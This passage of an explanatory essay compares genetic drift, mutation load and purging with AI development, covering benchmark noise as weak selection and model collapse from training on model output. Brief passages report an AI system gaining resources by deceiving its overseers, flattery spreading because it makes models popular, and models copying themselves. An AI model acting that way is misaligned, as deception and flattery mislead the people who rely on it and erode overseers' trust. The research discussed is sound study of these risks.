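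| Population | Ne | Fitness cost below which drift prevails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies, one pair | 1.9 | 26% | Fitness fell as inbreeding rose |
| Flies, five pairs | 8 | 6% | Offspring numbers fell, recovered and fell again |
| Flies, 20 pairs | 23 | 2% | Offspring numbers fell late in the experiment |
| Simulated kākāpō, extreme decline | 100 | 0.5% | Load rose |
| Stewart Island kākāpō | 300–600 | 0.1–0.2% | Fewer harmful variants than on the mainland |
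| Simulated Stewart Island kākāpō | 1,000 | 0.05% | Load fell below the mainland level |

Stewart Island's population was small compared with the mainland's, but large enough for selection to act on all but very mild flaws. In a population of five pairs, selection doesn't purge a flaw that removes one offspring in a hundred, even when every animal has two copies, because luck changes family sizes by much more than that.

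The island birds may still have considerable drift load. Dussex and colleagues predicted harm from DNA sequences but did not measure its effect on the birds. Many males have poor sperm, few eggs hatch, and only 51 birds were left by 1995, so drift may now be as strong as in the simulated extreme decline. *Genomic Architecture of Inbreeding Depression Associated With Hatching Failure* (2026) reports a population of 237 in December 2025 and links the hatching problem to inbreeding depression, so purging had clearly not removed every serious flaw.

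Some evidence suggests that mutation load estimated from DNA predicts survival. *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity* (2026) examined laboratory lines in which females had mated with either one male or several. When researchers forced the lines to inbreed, those with more harmful variants died out sooner. Mutation load predicted survival slightly better than the mating system did.

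*From individuals to communities* (2026) reports that harmful variants accumulated in the crested ibis after its numbers crashed, whereas Indian tigers and Arabian leopards show signs of purging. *Characterizing and Eliminating the Inbreeding Load* (2023) reports that few zoo populations show purging, and that the amount is usually small. *Dynamics of Deleterious Mutations and Purifying Selection in Small Population Isolates* (2025) compared many isolated wild populations and found that a population's past effective size predicted how well selection had removed mild flaws, but not how well it had removed severe ones. Kimura's formula implies much the same, since selection removes severe flaws from all but the smallest populations.

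A population can also lose most of its hidden flaws and still be worse off. *The relationship between genomic variation and genetic load* (2026) found that wall lizards on tiny islands near Sicily had 30 to 900 times less hidden load than Sicilian wall lizards, but about twice the expressed load, which comes from harmful variants present in two copies.

### A shortage of beneficial mutations

An extinction vortex is a feedback loop between falling fitness and falling population size, and mutational meltdown is the best-known kind. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) examine another kind, which they call mutational drought, in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*. As a population shrinks, it produces fewer beneficial mutations to offset its loss of fitness.

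The researchers' model calculates how much fitness a population gains per generation by fixing beneficial mutations and how much it loses by fixing harmful ones. They start from the critical size, where gains and losses cancel, then reduce the population slightly and see which changes more.

In the paper's main example, each animal has two new harmful mutations, and harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones by 1,000 to one. One copy of a harmful mutation reduces fitness by 0.9% on average, and one copy of a beneficial mutation increases it by 0.1%. The critical effective population size is about 3,666. In a stable environment, the drop in gains from beneficial mutations is 85% as large as the rise in losses from harmful ones, so meltdown is still slightly more important than drought, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

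Drought matters more if the environment is deteriorating. It becomes as important as meltdown when environmental change reduces the population's fitness by 10% in about 20,000 generations. If the same loss takes about 6,000 generations, drought is clearly more important, and the critical population size rises to 4,656. If beneficial mutations are ten times as common, drought becomes more important than meltdown only when the 10% loss happens within about 4,000 generations.

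Those figures are based on the assumption that each mutation spreads independently. When the researchers simulated whole genomes, in which neighbouring mutations are inherited together, the critical size in a stable environment rose to 4,613 and the 85% figure rose to 92%.

The model also assumes that two copies of a mutation have twice the effect of one, and that the animals form a single, undivided population. It describes the tipping point but not the decline that follows. Its estimate of harm comes from human genetic data, but the size of the effects of beneficial mutations is largely a guess, and the critical population size depends heavily on it. In the researchers' approximation, making these effects ten times as large cuts the critical population size to about a fifth. The comparison between drought and meltdown depends much less on this guess.

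Large populations fix many harmful mutations too, although small populations are usually thought to fail because they accumulate flaws that large ones avoid. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, simulated a population of 20,000 for 200,000 generations. It fixed 56,255 harmful mutations and only 6,387 beneficial ones, but its fitness still rose because the average beneficial mutation had about a hundred times the effect of the average harmful one. If large populations persist this way, a population that has purged its worst flaws may still be too small to produce the improvements it needs. This danger develops over thousands of generations, so experiments like those on the flies are far too short to detect it.

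### Domesticated yeast and maize

Breeders often start from a few individuals and then select for particular traits. Harmful variants can therefore spread by drift, or by hitchhiking with the variants that breeders want. Plech, de Visser and Korona (2013) looked for the effects of this in yeast in *Heterosis Is Prevalent Among Domesticated but not Wild Strains of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. They crossed 22 strains in all 231 possible combinations and measured growth in 11 environments. Among hybrids between domesticated strains, 82% grew faster than the average of their parents. The figure for hybrids between wild strains was 51%, which is about what chance would give. Among the domesticated strains, more distantly related parents generally produced a larger gain.

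This suggests that domesticated strains had accumulated different harmful mutations, but not necessarily through drift. Domesticated yeast may also face weaker selection in comfortable surroundings, and it may fertilise itself less often, which lets recessive flaws stay hidden. Plech and colleagues made each parent strain by duplicating a single set of chromosomes, so any flaw in that set was present in two copies, even if the original strain also had a good copy. The gain from crossing could therefore come partly from flaws that had never become fixed in the original strains. On average, the domesticated parents also did not grow significantly more slowly than the wild ones.

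In *Unraveling Prevalence and Effects of Deleterious Mutations in Maize Elite Lines*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 350 inbred maize lines from several decades of breeding in China and the United States. They judged a mutation's likely harm by how consistently other plant species had kept the original version. Slightly harmful variants were about 4% more common in the newer American lines than in the older ones, while moderately and strongly harmful variants were about 17% less common. Chinese lines showed a similar but weaker pattern. In both countries, the number of fixed harmful variants rose with each breeding era.

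Sun and colleagues attribute the spread of slightly harmful mutations to drift and the loss of severely harmful ones to selection. Harmless variants also became more common, which suggests that selection barely acted on the slightly harmful ones, though hitchhiking could have had the same effect. Genes whose activity had changed over the eras, and which breeders had therefore probably selected, had fewer harmful mutations in and near them than other genes did. This is weak evidence against hitchhiking as the main cause, because these genes may tolerate less damage.

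Farmers mostly plant hybrids, which hide many of these flaws. In 120 commercial hybrids, slightly harmful variants were paired with a good copy more often than harmless variants of the same kind were. Modern maize can therefore yield well even though its parent lines have accumulated flaws. In sorghum and soybean, by contrast, which mostly fertilise themselves, harmful mutations became less common after domestication. Self-fertilisation regularly exposes recessive flaws to selection, so a history of breeding from few plants does not by itself determine how much load a crop will have.

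## What would count as an allele, a population and fitness in AI?

The best AI counterpart for each genetic term depends on the purpose of the comparison. The population could be the text that a model learns from, the models that developers build on, or the copies that people use. Drift is strong in some of these populations and almost absent in others. Fitness is the chance that developers keep a model and build on it, whether or not the model is good for people.

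### Three possible populations

| | Training samples | Model lineages | Deployed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One word or example in the training data | One trained model | One running copy |
| Allele | A word form, a fact or a way of answering | An inherited ability or behaviour | The installed version of the model |
| Generation | One round of writing text and training on it | One new model or release | One update |
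| Inheritance | Training reproduces the frequencies in the sample | Copied weights, fine-tuning, merging or distillation | Exact copying of a file |
| Source of drift | Which examples the sample happens to include | Noisy tests and commercial luck | Almost none |
| Source of selection | Filters on what people publish or keep | Choices by developers and customers | The choice of update |

Riis treats public text as the population and word forms as the alleles. Drift comes from the finite size of each new batch of text, and selection comes from publishing, ranking and checking, which let only some text through. Gilestro treats a single model's training sample as the population and "items" as the alleles, where each item stands for a fact, an ability or a way of behaving.

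These two versions differ in how widely models would share a resulting flaw. Every model that learns from public text loses a word form that vanishes from it, while an item that vanishes from one model's training sample is lost only to that model and its descendants. Fixation within a sample means that one answer has displaced the alternatives there, but models from other sources may still answer differently.

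Gilestro uses a second analogy in the same paper's experiments on merging, where the allele is a convention, such as answering a two-way question with "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "2". The two conventions are alternatives at one locus, and a model can have only one.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats whole trained models as the organisms. Training one model then counts as development, like an animal's growth from an egg. Evolution happens when developers copy, modify, distil or abandon finished models. The inherited trait is the set of distinctions a model can make, such as whether it can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. Fitness is performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar mapping in a table, which equates a generation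 with one cycle of improving a model or agent.

Dalla Riva gives conditions under which lineages would evolve in the biological sense. Descendants must resemble their parents, models must differ in ways they pass on, and success in use must make developers more likely to keep or copy a model. If these conditions hold, success depends only on a model's own performance, and the tasks stay much the same, then the population follows a Wright-Fisher model with selection and mutation. Dalla Riva considers these conditions more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny models than for the commercial market, where a company may well choose a model because its partners already use it, so that a model's success depends on how common it already is.

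*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) tracked the licence, language and task of two million models on Hugging Face and found that models often inherited these traits from their parents. When traits did change, they overwhelmingly changed in particular directions. Drift cannot explain that pattern because it favours no direction.

How a model reproduces also affects what it passes on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models copied themselves in several ways. Copying the weights required no training, but mutations in the weights broke the models' ability to copy themselves, and populations either collapsed or switched mutation off. Copying by teaching, in which one model trains another, took a lot of compute and lost much of the parent's knowledge.

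The predicted rate of drift depends heavily on what counts as the population. In an idealised population with n gene copies, drift removes an average of 1/n of the heterozygosity per generation. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 examples, the model is one of four lineages on the market, and a million copies of it are running. The loss per generation is 0.01% if the population is the examples, 25% if it is the lineages, and 0.0001% if it is the copies.

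Lineages are the most useful population for studying flaws that all deployed systems share, because a flaw is universal when every lineage in use has it. Training samples help explain how a lineage acquired the flaw, and the number of copies affects how many people encounter it.

### Why a million copies do not make a large population

Drift is weak in a large population because every gene copy in the next generation is a separate draw, and the chance effects of a million draws nearly cancel out. When a developer chooses a new version of a model and sends it to a million devices, that choice is the only draw. If that version has a new flaw, the flaw goes from none of the devices to all of them in one step.

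Even a million bacteria descended from a single cell vary more than copies of a model file. Each bacterium makes its own errors when it copies its DNA, so selection soon has differences to act on, whereas copying a file normally produces none.

Statisticians have a formula for observations that resemble one another. If n observations come in groups of m, and members of a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

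n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. A million identical copies form one group with a correlation of 1, so they are worth one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about test questions: a group with perfectly correlated scores counts as a single observation.

Deployed copies can differ in practice, because customers give them different instructions and tools, and some postpone updates. A large fleet is also used in more unusual situations than a small one, so people may discover a rare flaw sooner. But if the flaw is in the weights, the fleet contains no unaffected copy that could replace the others.

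### The effective number of lineages

A better measure of variety is the effective number of lineages, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each lineage's share of the deployed systems. If one lineage has 70% of the systems and three others have 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and the effective number is about 1.9. If all four had equal shares, the effective number would be 4.

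The sum is also the chance that two systems picked at random belong to the same lineage, which is 52% here. The chance that they belong to different lineages, 48%, is the heterozygosity, with lineages in place of alleles. Gilestro measures the diversity of a model's knowledge in the same way.

The result depends on which models count as one lineage. If developers distilled two of the smaller models from the largest one, the three form a single lineage with 90% of the market, and the effective number is only 1.2.

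The effective number of lineages measures diversity at one moment, whereas Ne determines how fast chance changes the shares. Two markets could both have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and therefore an effective number of 1.9. In one, long contracts might keep the shares fixed for years. In the other, customers might switch every few months because of small, partly random differences in test scores, which would make drift much faster. Using 1.9 as Ne in Kimura's formula would therefore give a meaningless answer. To estimate Ne, a researcher would have to follow the shares over many releases and separate chance from the effects of price and quality.

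### Two meanings of harm

A flaw in an AI system can harm people, and it can make developers less likely to keep the model. The selection coefficient measures only the second effect. In animals the two kinds of harm are hard to separate, because a mutation that leaves its carriers with fewer offspring both damages the population and tends to disappear, though mutations that only affect competition between males are an exception. In AI, a flaw can have either effect without the other.

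In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) defines fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to a system's descendants, and treats usefulness to people as a separate quantity. If people allocate resources by their own judgement, a system that deceives them can gain fitness without being more useful.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) assigned every "belief" in a simulated model an effect on the model's test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation. Eicher varied the correlation between the two quantities from 0 to 1. The average true value rose from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one. The average test score ended between 0.39 and 0.43 at every setting, so nobody could have told these populations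 apart from their test scores alone.

Selecting more strongly for high scores made beliefs reach fixation sooner but hardly changed their final value. With a correlation of 0.8, Eicher's formula implies that about one in ten of the beliefs present before selection both raises the test score and does harm. The simulation assumes that both numbers follow a bell curve, so it cannot show how common such beliefs are in real models.

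Drift load concerns flaws that harm people but barely affect a model's prospects. If a chatbot insults customers, its developer will probably withdraw it. Flattery may do harm and still make a model more popular, in which case selection spreads it without drift. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of one rarely used drug could endanger a patient, yet it might be just as likely to survive as one that gives the right dose.

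For AI, the formula for genetic load also has to change, so that it measures lost value to people instead of lost fitness. Otherwise, a flaw that developers never notice would add nothing to the load, however much damage it did.

### Test noise as weak selection

Developers often choose between candidate models by testing them, and the result depends partly on which questions the test contains. Suppose two candidates answer about 80% of questions correctly, but one has a flaw that lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point. Each answers a separate set of 1,000 random questions, and the developer keeps the one with the higher score.

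1. The standard error of a score, which is its typical distance from the model's true ability, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points.
2. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.79 points.
3. The flawed candidate wins if luck favours it by more than half a point. This happens about 39% of the time.

If the flaw did not lower its score, the flawed candidate would win 50% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.57 points, and it wins about 19% of the time.

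The size of the test corresponds to population size. The flawed candidate's chance of being chosen is 78% of a neutral variant's on the shorter test and 38% on the longer one. In a population of 50 animals, mutations that reduce fitness by about 0.24% and 0.86% per copy would have the same chances of fixation relative to a neutral mutation. But if a mutation reduces fitness by half as much, selection against it is just as effective in a population twice as large, whereas if a flaw lowers the score by half as much, the developer needs four times as many questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

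Small losses can add up. Suppose a developer makes ten such choices in a row, each between the current model and a version with a new half-point flaw. With 1,000-question tests, the developer will accept about four of the flaws and lose about two points in all. Real candidates also include improvements, and the same test would accept a half-point improvement 61% of the time. The model therefore gets worse on average only if flaws outnumber improvements of the same size by more than about 1.6 to 1.

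Giving both candidates the same questions reduces the noise, because an unusually hard set of questions then lowers both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. For a model with accuracy p, the variance of the difference on one question was usually about p(1 − p), roughly half what separate questions would give. The noise is lower still for closely related models, which tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows how often the flawed candidate would win.

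| Test | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each candidate | 39% | 19% |
| Same questions, typical pair of models | 35% | 11% |
| Same questions, one model right and the other wrong on only 5% of them | 24% | 1.3% |

Developers who compare two fine-tuned versions of one model may be close to the last row. They can reduce the noise further by averaging several answers to each question, since a model's answers often vary between attempts. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the models get separate questions and answer each one once. Two to four points are enough if they get the same questions and their answers are averaged.

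A half-point difference is still hard to detect. In one example, Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. On the same assumptions, detecting a half-point difference would take about 35,000.

Many tests are also less informative than their length suggests, much as Ne is usually smaller than the head count. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems built from templates with changeable details. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Scores on problems from the same template were correlated at about 0.74. By the formula for correlated observations, a test of 1,000 problems, ten from each of 100 templates, is only as informative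 as about 130 independent questions. A candidate with a half-point flaw would win about 46% of the time on separate tests of this kind.

Clustering is less of a problem in some other tests. Qiu found that 40 programming tasks from two software projects were about as informative as 26 tasks picked at random from all the projects.

People who publish test results often take too little account of this uncertainty. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of analysing benchmarks may fail to quantify it accurately. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual way of calculating error bars suits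 tests with thousands of questions but underestimates the uncertainty of small, specialised ones.

These findings concern published scores. Developers may also run private tests and watch how customers react, so luck may matter less in their decisions than any single benchmark would suggest.

### What a longer test cannot fix

Many tests use another AI model to judge the answers, and judges disagree. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three AI judges to examine 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for about 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. In the paper's safety and political examples, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53–70% too small.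 Adding questions does not remove the error caused by differences in strictness, because a lenient judge is lenient on the new questions too.

The effect on selection depends on how a developer uses judges. If the same judge scores every candidate, selection steadily favours the behaviours that judge scores highly. If the developer changes judges with each release, a behaviour may have an advantage in one release and lose it in the next. This resembles Kimura's example of erratic selection, in which even a very large population usually loses a variant that is beneficial on average.

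A flaw that neither tests nor customers detect has a selection coefficient of zero. A candidate with such a flaw wins half the time against an otherwise equal rival, whether the test has 1,000 questions or ten million. A longer test can help only if it has greater coverage, which Eicher defines as the proportion of beliefs that a test can detect at all. A flaw outside the test's coverage can also spread by hitchhiking, if the training that caused it improved the model's score.

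Rare flaws are nearly as safe from selection. If a flaw affects one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has a 90% chance of missing it, even if the wrong answer could kill someone. But a developer who suspects the flaw can write 20 questions about it and easily reject a candidate that fails them all. Selection coefficients in AI therefore depend partly on what developers think to test. In Eicher's simulations, updating the test reduced harmful beliefs significantly only when combined with better evaluators and a supply of new variants.

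## Does training on model output behave like genetic drift?

Training on model output behaves exactly like genetic drift if the model only records how often each item occurs. When developers repeatedly retrain such a model on samples of its own output, it loses variety at the same rate as a small population. Real neural networks also make errors that push their output in particular directions. Developers can prevent most of the loss of variety by keeping their old data when they add new data.

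### Where the match is exact

Suppose a model answers a question in several ways, and training only copies the frequency of each answer in the training data. A developer draws n answers from the model, trains a new model on them, and repeats the process with the new model. If 30 out of 100 answers are A, the new model gives A 30% of the time. Each answer is an independent random draw, so this is the Wright-Fisher process, with n in place of the number of gene copies.

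Riis also covers the case in which only part of the text is new. If an item has a share p of the text, and each round replaces a fraction a of the text with n fresh words from the model, the item's next share is

(1 − a)p + aK/n

where K is the number of times the item appears among the n words. K is np on average, so the expected share remains p. The variance of the next share is

a²p(1 − p)/n

When a is 1, each round replaces all the text, and this is the variance of the Wright-Fisher model. If n is 10,000, the share of a word that starts at 1% typically changes by about 0.1 percentage points per round. If each round replaces only a tenth of the text, the change is about 0.01 points. Partial replacement also protects rare words. A fresh batch misses a word with probability (1 − p)^n, but the word disappears for good only if no older text contains it.

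Under full replacement, heterozygosity falls by a fraction 1/n per round on average, as in a population with n gene copies. This is because everything the new model produces is a copy of one of the n sampled answers. Two of its answers therefore have a 1/n chance of being copies of the same one, in which case they must be identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two answers from the old model did. After t rounds, the expected fraction remaining is

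(1 − 1/n)^t

In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived the same law for a simple language model that predicts the next word from the preceding ones. Their model treats each context, or possible run of preceding words, as a separate case. They showed that the usual training method, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the word that actually came next, then makes the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. Real language models share information between similar contexts, so the result does not apply exactly to them.

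In this model, n counts only the examples for one context. A developer might train on a million examples, of which 200 concern a particular question. The answers to that question would drift as fast as gene frequencies in a population with 200 gene copies.

The comparison between learning and genetic drift is older than large language models. In *Words as alleles*, Reali and Griffiths (2010) showed that a simple model of how each generation of speakers learns words from the last is equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model, even though words are learned and genes are passed on by copying DNA. With no selection among words, the model reproduced the S-shaped curve by which a new form replaces an old one, the distribution of word frequencies, and the relationship between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction, all of which were already known. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) extended the approach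 to learners that infer the structure of a sequence as well as the frequencies in it. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, made the connection to language models but argued that image generators need a different genetic model.

### What happens to a neutral flaw?

A flaw is neutral if it does not affect which outputs enter the next training set. Seddik and colleagues proved that if each model trains only on the previous model's outputs, the chain eventually gives only one answer in a given context, and each answer's chance of being that one equals its starting frequency. A neutral flaw in 1% of outputs therefore has a 1% chance of reaching fixation and a 99% chance of disappearing. The same odds apply to rare good conduct, such as a useful warning in 1% of answers.

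Drift by itself concentrates flaws in some chains of models without raising their expected rate, just as it does not make harmful alleles more common on average. Out of a thousand separate chains that start with a flaw in 1% of outputs, about ten will end up with it in every output. If all systems come from a single chain, there is a 1% chance that every system has the flaw in every output.

An unchanged average can still mean a loss if people benefit from variety. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. In 100 attempts, the model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. Once drift is complete, 5% of chains always solve the problem and the other 95% never do, so the chance of success in 100 attempts drops to 5%. Recessive variants are a similar exception in genetics.

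Facts and abilities are also more vulnerable than the arithmetic for a single question suggests. In Gilestro's model, all the items compete for the same n places in a sample. A chain that starts with 1,000 facts can drift until one fact has all the probability and the other 999 are lost. An animal's genes do not compete this way, because each locus keeps some allele whatever happens elsewhere in the genome. Drift is therefore a more natural explanation for missing knowledge than for a bad habit that has replaced a good one.

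### How long does it take?

Drift reduces overall diversity very slowly unless the sample is small. Diversity falls below half its starting value in generation 139 with 200 samples per generation, but only after about 693,000 generations with a million. Complete fixation, the loss of all variety, takes longer. In a chain of models with n samples per generation, every item descends from a single original one after about 2n generations on average, so a chain with 200 samples takes up to about 400 generations on average to reach fixation.

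Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the same kind of calculation to argue that total collapse is no practical threat. The public internet contains roughly a quadrillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If chance alone were at work, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a collapse. But a huge sample can contain very few examples on a particular question, and rare items can disappear long before overall diversity changes.

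A rare item's risk of being lost depends mainly on the expected number of copies in each sample. The table gives approximate chances of loss under full replacement, for large samples in which the item is rare.

| Expected copies in the first sample | Lost after one generation | Lost within five | Lost within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 4% | 18% |
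| 100 | practically never | practically never | 3 in 100 million |

Only items that occur about once per sample or less are at serious risk of disappearing within a few generations. A flaw in 1% of a million outputs has about 10,000 copies, so it is in no danger. If a flaw affects 1% of the answers to a question with only 200 examples, there will be two copies on average, and a 13% chance of losing the flaw in the first generation.

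In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati and colleagues calculated when a chain will lose its first item. They treat each item's frequency as a separate random process, which gives a probability of about e^(−2np/t) that an item with starting frequency p has disappeared by generation t. An item with 20 expected copies has a 14% chance of disappearing within 20 generations and a 67% chance within 100. Multiplying all the items' survival probabilities gives the chance that none has disappeared by generation t. The average wait for the first loss is proportional to n.

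In one simulation with 100 items and a million samples per generation, the first item vanished after an average of about 46 generations, as the formula predicted. Diversity would have taken about 693,000 generations to halve. A developer who tracked only overall diversity would not notice the first item disappear.

Benati and colleagues also tested the formula on a small neural network. They trained it on sequences that moved among 30 states according to fixed probabilities, then repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 samples of its own predictions until it could no longer produce one of the states. Over 100 repetitions, this took about 311 retrainings on average, and the distribution of waiting times closely matched the predicted one. With only 100 repetitions, the test could miss a modest departure from the formula, and the researchers left tests on large language models to future work. Still,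 this is good evidence that drift can control the loss of rare items in a trained network, at least when the task is simple and the samples are large.

### Real networks smooth or sharpen

Gilestro compared several kinds of network with pure drift and found that they departed from it in opposite directions. Two networks that generated sequences smoothed their training data, giving some probability to items absent from it. They lost variety more slowly than drift predicts but also retained spurious items. An image generator sharpened its data, producing common kinds of image more often than they occurred in the training set, so it lost variety faster than drift predicts.

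The image generator first learned from 30 kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. In each generation, Gilestro trained a fresh copy only on the previous copy's drawings. After fifteen generations, all the drawings were of one blurred kind.

Smoothing resembles mutation because it can bring back an item that has disappeared. A smoothing network may still produce every kind of item but in badly wrong proportions, so counting the surviving kinds understates the damage. Many of the items it introduces will be mistakes, which could supply the bias towards harmful mutations that drift load requires. Gilestro's experiments measured the loss of variety but did not test whether such mistakes accumulate and become fixed.

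Sharpening changes how common a flaw is even when chance plays no part. Suppose each round of training raises the odds of an answer to the power of 1.1, and 60% of a model's answers to some question contain a flaw. The odds of a flawed answer, initially 1.5 to 1, become 1.56 to 1 after one round, or 61%. The flaw is in 74% of answers after ten rounds and 94% after 20. A flaw that starts in 1% of answers falls to about one answer in 150,000 after ten rounds. Sharpening therefore tends to remove rare flaws and rare good conduct, and to make whatever is already common universal. Under pure drift, a flaw in 60% of answers would have a 40% chance of disappearing.

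A language model trained on its own output can lose distinctive phrases even when all their words survive. Riis trained a model to predict each word from the two before it, first on Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and then repeatedly on its own output, with 120,000 tokens per generation. As rare word pairs disappeared, the model more often had to predict from one preceding word or none, which made its prose more generic. Riis does not claim that modern language models work like this one, but argues that training on the same text pulls them towards the same word frequencies.

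Drift explains even less of what Yoon and colleagues found in images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which makes an image by gradually removing noise, on pictures that the previous version had generated. They started each round from the original pretrained model. Quality began to fall in the third round, and the pictures became unrecognisable two or three rounds later. Changing 11 other aspects of the set-up, such as the learning rate and the size of the dataset, did not prevent this.

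The guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its text description, was the setting that mattered most. Low guidance made the pictures blurrier in each round, and high guidance filled them with exaggerated detail and repeated patterns. Yoon and colleagues treat this as selection rather than drift, which alone would not push the images in opposite directions depending on the setting. In their model, high guidance is like breeding only from the 5% of images with the most fine detail, and low guidance is like breeding from the bottom 30%. The average amount of detail then moves steadily in one direction while its variance settles at a constant level.

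The theory does not fix these percentages in advance, so its good fit to the images is only moderate evidence for it. The images also became less varied in every experiment, so drift may have contributed. But a developer who saw the same defect in all the images would be wrong to conclude that chance had put it there.

### How model collapse became a controversy

Concern about these feedback loops grew after Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described them as model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses rare content. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The paper identifies three sources of error, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still uses to explain the process:

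- Statistical error arises because every training set is a finite sample.
- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- Approximation error comes from the training method, which may favour some solutions over others.

Only statistical error is drift. The others can push every chain in the same direction, and they would remain even with unlimited data.

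In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from the articles and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. The first fine-tuned model scored 34, and later models trained without the original data did 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

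This experiment does not isolate drift. The researchers generated text with beam search, which sharpens the output by looking for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Later models produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, as expected from sharpening. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, which is closer to mutation than to drift.

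### What if developers keep the old data?

Most early studies assumed that each model's output replaces all previous data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then had each model write a new set of stories as large as the original. The error on real stories rose from one model to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated.

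Accumulation also gave later models more training data, which might have explained the difference. The researchers tested this by training each model on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the original stories didn't come only from having more data.

Experiments with other kinds of data had less consistent results. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules stayed about as accurate over eight rounds of accumulation. A face generator slowly got worse, and its pictures lost details such as glasses but kept the main differences between faces. Yoon and colleagues also found that accumulating all earlier images did not stop their image generators from deteriorating.

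Riis's equation explains why accumulation limits drift so well. If every synthetic batch is as large as the original dataset, the newest batch's share of the pool, a, is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. Each round adds variance in proportion to a², and 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... adds up to only about 0.645. The total variance therefore stays below that of a single round of full replacement, where a is 1, however many models developers train.

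If models copied frequencies faithfully and developers never discarded data, drift would bring almost no trait to fixation. With 200 samples per batch, a chain of such models would lose about 0.3% of its heterozygosity in total. With 10,000 samples per batch, a neutral flaw in 1% of outputs would typically end up within about 0.1 percentage points of where it started. Rare good conduct would also survive.

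In practice, developers may train on only part of the accumulated data. A model could then miss a rare item by chance, but the next model might pick it up because the item is still in the pool. Schaeffer and colleagues report that errors appear to level off in this case, though nobody had proved this in general.

Larger samples help even if developers discard the old data. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) consider a chain of models that each estimate the average of a bell curve from the previous model's output. Each round moves the estimate by a random amount, and larger samples make these moves smaller. The table shows how far the estimate typically strays, in standard deviations of the curve, if the first sample has 100 items.

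| Size of later samples | Typical error after 100 rounds | If the chain continues forever |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| 100, 200, 300 and so on | 0.25 | Grows without limit, but very slowly |
| 200, 400, 800 and so on | 0.14 | Stays at 0.14 |

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the sample size must grow faster than linearly from round to round to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the estimation method is biased. Doubling the sample every round soon becomes impossible, so keeping old data is more practical. Fresh real data also help, much as immigrants restore lost alleles to a small population.

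### The current state of the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. One earlier study had found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Its authors called this collapse because the error had increased, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. Some of the definitions correspond to genetic drift much better than others:

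| What researchers have called collapse | Closest equivalent in genetics |
|---|---|
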